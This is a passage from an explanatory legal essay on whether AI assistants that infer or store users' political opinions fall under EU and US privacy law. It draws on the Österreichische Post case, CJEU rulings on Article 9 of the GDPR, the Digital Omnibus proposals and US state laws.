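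The argument from the ballot applies most strongly to stored estimates. If an assistant forms an estimate during one conversation and then discards it, no one can seize it later. But a company that stores estimates for several hundred million users has something close to a list of how they vote, and a future owner or government could use it for purposes the company never intended.

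## What the law says about inferred political opinions

From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, collected information on Austrians' political leanings and used an algorithm to sort addresses into target groups by social and demographic criteria, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right to compensation* (2023). Post could then assign a named person a likely affinity with a party, much as an AI assistant might from the person's parish, trade and town. It sold such data to organisations for targeted advertising. Journalists who exposed the practice in January 2019 reported that Post held party affinities for about 2.2 million people, roughly a quarter of the population.

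One of these people sued. Post had calculated, without his consent, that he had a high affinity with a particular party. JD Supra reports that the attribution offended him and that he described great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. RDIPP's *The CJEU on compensation of non-material damages arising from violation of GDPR* (2023) explains that he sought an order to stop the processing and €1,000 in compensation. Post hadn't passed the estimate on to anyone, so his complaint was about Post making and recording it.

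Austria's Supreme Court upheld the plaintiff's first claim. It ruled that the affinity Post had calculated for him was special category data because it "imputed a political opinion to the plaintiff", and that Post had acted unlawfully by processing it without his explicit consent (CMS). The court referred the question of damages to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-300/21.

In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to show damage and show that the breach caused it. But the damage needn't be financial, and national courts may not require it to reach a certain level of seriousness, as Austrian law had done. The Court left it to the Austrian courts to decide whether this man's upset qualified. EU Law Live quotes a critic who thought the ruling did not help judges understand what non-material damage is.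 Compensation of €1,000 for each of 2.2 million people would have cost Post €2.2 billion.

Austria's data protection authority had separately fined Post €18 million in October 2019. A federal court annulled the fine a year later because the authority hadn't identified a person whose conduct it could attribute to the company. The court did not find that the guesses were lawful. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German landlord Deutsche Wohnen, that authorities can fine a company without identifying such a person, which removed the ground for the annulment.

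### When a guess counts as a political opinion

Post broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and several other things. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves.

The Court of Justice has rejected most of the argument a company might make that a score based on someone's age and address reveals nothing about that person's opinions. The argument would be that the score only describes how similar people vote and may be wrong.

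Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests. An ethics commission would have published the declaration online with his partner's name. A partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that Article 9 covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

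C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta's practice of collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. Some of those visits could reveal sensitive facts. The Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Article 9 therefore still applies when an assistant labels a Democrat "Republican". This seems right, since an employer who punishes people for their politics will also punish those who are mislabelled.

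Expressing the guess as a probability doesn't help much either. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even though some customers may have been buying for someone else. The Court has not said how low the probability can go before a guess stops counting, so whether a 57% estimate counts is arguable, although Post's affinities were also statistical estimates.

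The main dispute is whether data counts as political when someone could infer a person's politics from it but nobody has yet done so. On a broad reading of C-184/20, "electrician" and a postcode would be political data because both correlate with votes, and almost everything a company holds would then fall under Article 9. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, takes a narrower view in its guidelines on social media targeting. Under the guidelines, using data to classify people by their politics triggers Article 9, even if the classification is false, but merely holding data that would allow the inference does not.

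### An electrician in Linz

The GDPR mainly protects people in the EU, so it would do little for the electrician in Ohio. If the electrician lived in Linz, Austria, the mention of Mass would be special category data even before the assistant inferred anything from it, because it reveals a religious belief. The trade and the town would be ordinary personal data.

The law is hardest to apply to a passing guess within one answer. Post wrote a party next to a name, but a model that assumes the user is conservative while writing a paragraph may leave no record of it. The company could argue that it has revealed nothing to anyone. However, the GDPR's definition of processing includes using data as well as storing it, and C-252/21 makes the company's purpose irrelevant. If the guess slanted the answer about tariffs, the company would seem to have used an inferred opinion. None of these judgments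 concerned an unrecorded guess, though, so this argument is not settled law. The electrician would also have trouble proving that the model had guessed.

The electrician's remark, "I'm just back from Mass", doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour. Explicit consent means agreeing to a specified use, which the electrician didn't do, and the remark wasn't made public because the chat was private.

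A stored memory that reads "probably votes for the People's Party" is much closer to what Post did, and it would need explicit consent. This would be true even if the company never shared the note, since Post had not shared the claimant's affinity either. The electrician could demand a copy of the note and have the company correct or erase it. Storing political opinions that users state themselves also requires an exception to Article 9's ban. Claude's opt-in for saving political information is closer to what Article 9 requires than a memory that records it by default.

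A note that says only "electrician, small town near Linz" is subject to less strict legal conditions, even though a later model could guess the person's party from it. On the Board's narrower view, Article 9 would apply only once the model made that guess.

### Advertising and faces

The rules are strictest for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, lets advertisers use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It bans targeting based on profiling with special category data, even with consent. A party therefore could not pay an assistant's maker to reach Catholics who the assistant infers are wavering conservatives. The regulation covers campaign messages and paid political messages, so it does not apply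 to an ordinary answer about tariffs, even a slanted one.

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing commercial ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Whether a chatbot counts as an "online platform" under the Act is debatable. Either way, the GDPR lets anyone object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

The AI Act's ban on inferring political opinions is narrow. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their politics, race, religion or similar traits. It could apply to an assistant that guessed a user's party from a photograph, or perhaps from the sound of a voice, but it doesn't apply to one that guesses from what the user types.

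### The attempt to narrow Article 9

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to undoing much of this. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, that would have limited Article 9's stronger protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. A party affinity computed from age and address would presumably have lost that protection, though the GDPR's ordinary rules would still have applied to it. Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission: Or How to Kill Data Protection Fast* (2025) criticised the package.

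The Commission dropped the change from the proposal it published on 19 November, leaving the definition of special category data as it was (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The Board's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal would add an exception for AI, allowing companies to process special category data that end up in a training set or a model unintentionally. The Board and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) welcomed the aim but wanted the wording refined. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, limits the exception to "incidental and residual" processing and says that it should not cover data collected through prompts. It also excludes cases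 in which the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. If a company can't erase such data from a model, it must keep the model from using them to produce outputs. Under that wording, a company whose assistant guessed a user's party to tailor an answer could not rely on the exception.

A separate article covers companies' "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb argues that the version the member states approved would make nearly all such use lawful without asking anyone. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also calls the legal basis shaky but notes that people would keep a right to object. This provision matters more for the electrician's trade and town than for a guess about their vote, because Article 9 sets an additional condition for political opinions.

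None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, Rudl reports. Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions to consider, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and Rudl expects it to reach a position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. As of December 2026, Article 9 therefore still covers inferred opinions as fully as it did when Post lost.

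### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states had passed comprehensive ones by the end of 2025. These laws give extra protection to "sensitive" data, which usually includes religious belief, health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation but not political opinion. Under Virginia's law, for example, a company needs consent to process data revealing that a user is Catholic, but its list of sensitive data does not include party affiliation.

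California's list of sensitive personal information includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, but not political opinions. The state does count inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a company what it knows about them are entitled to see inferences the company generated itself. A Californian could therefore see a company's stored guess about their politics, while a user in Ohio would have no comparable right.

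President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle includes the rule against hidden partisan judgments that Hall was responding to. Contracts must hold vendors to both principles, and if an agency ends a contract for non-compliance, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

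The order does not address guessing a user's politics. Its rule on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so an unintended bias from training towards a user's presumed party might not break it. The order also does not cover consumer products, so it does not apply to the electrician's own ChatGPT account.

The Privacy Act of 1974 may matter more if a federal agency runs an assistant with memory. The Act generally bars agencies from keeping records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the individual authorises the record or it is part of legitimate law enforcement. A note that a citizen attends party meetings would be such a record, but it is less clear whether a guess about the citizen's party would count.

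### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protected people better against the collection of their data than against conclusions drawn from that data. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk cases, meaning inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

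In the electrician's case, this would mean explaining why it is acceptable to guess someone's party from their parish, and why the assistant needs that guess to answer a question about tariffs. The second would be hard to explain, since the assistant can give everyone the same answer.

No legislature has adopted the right in this form. The judgments since 2022 have weakened the case for applying it to political opinions, because Article 9 now clearly covers inferences. The GDPR also already requires fairness, accuracy and the use of no more data than necessary. The proposal would add most for inferences outside Article 9, such as a guess that someone is careless with money. Companies can object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, and that "acceptable" is too vague a standard to plan around.

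The demand for reliability also creates a problem, because a company could show that its guesses about people's politics are accurate only by comparing them with people's real politics, and so collecting the information that the right is supposed to protect. A company that managed this would have met the condition by improving its guesses. Only the other two conditions, which concern whether anyone should make the guess, however accurate it is, could then rule it out.
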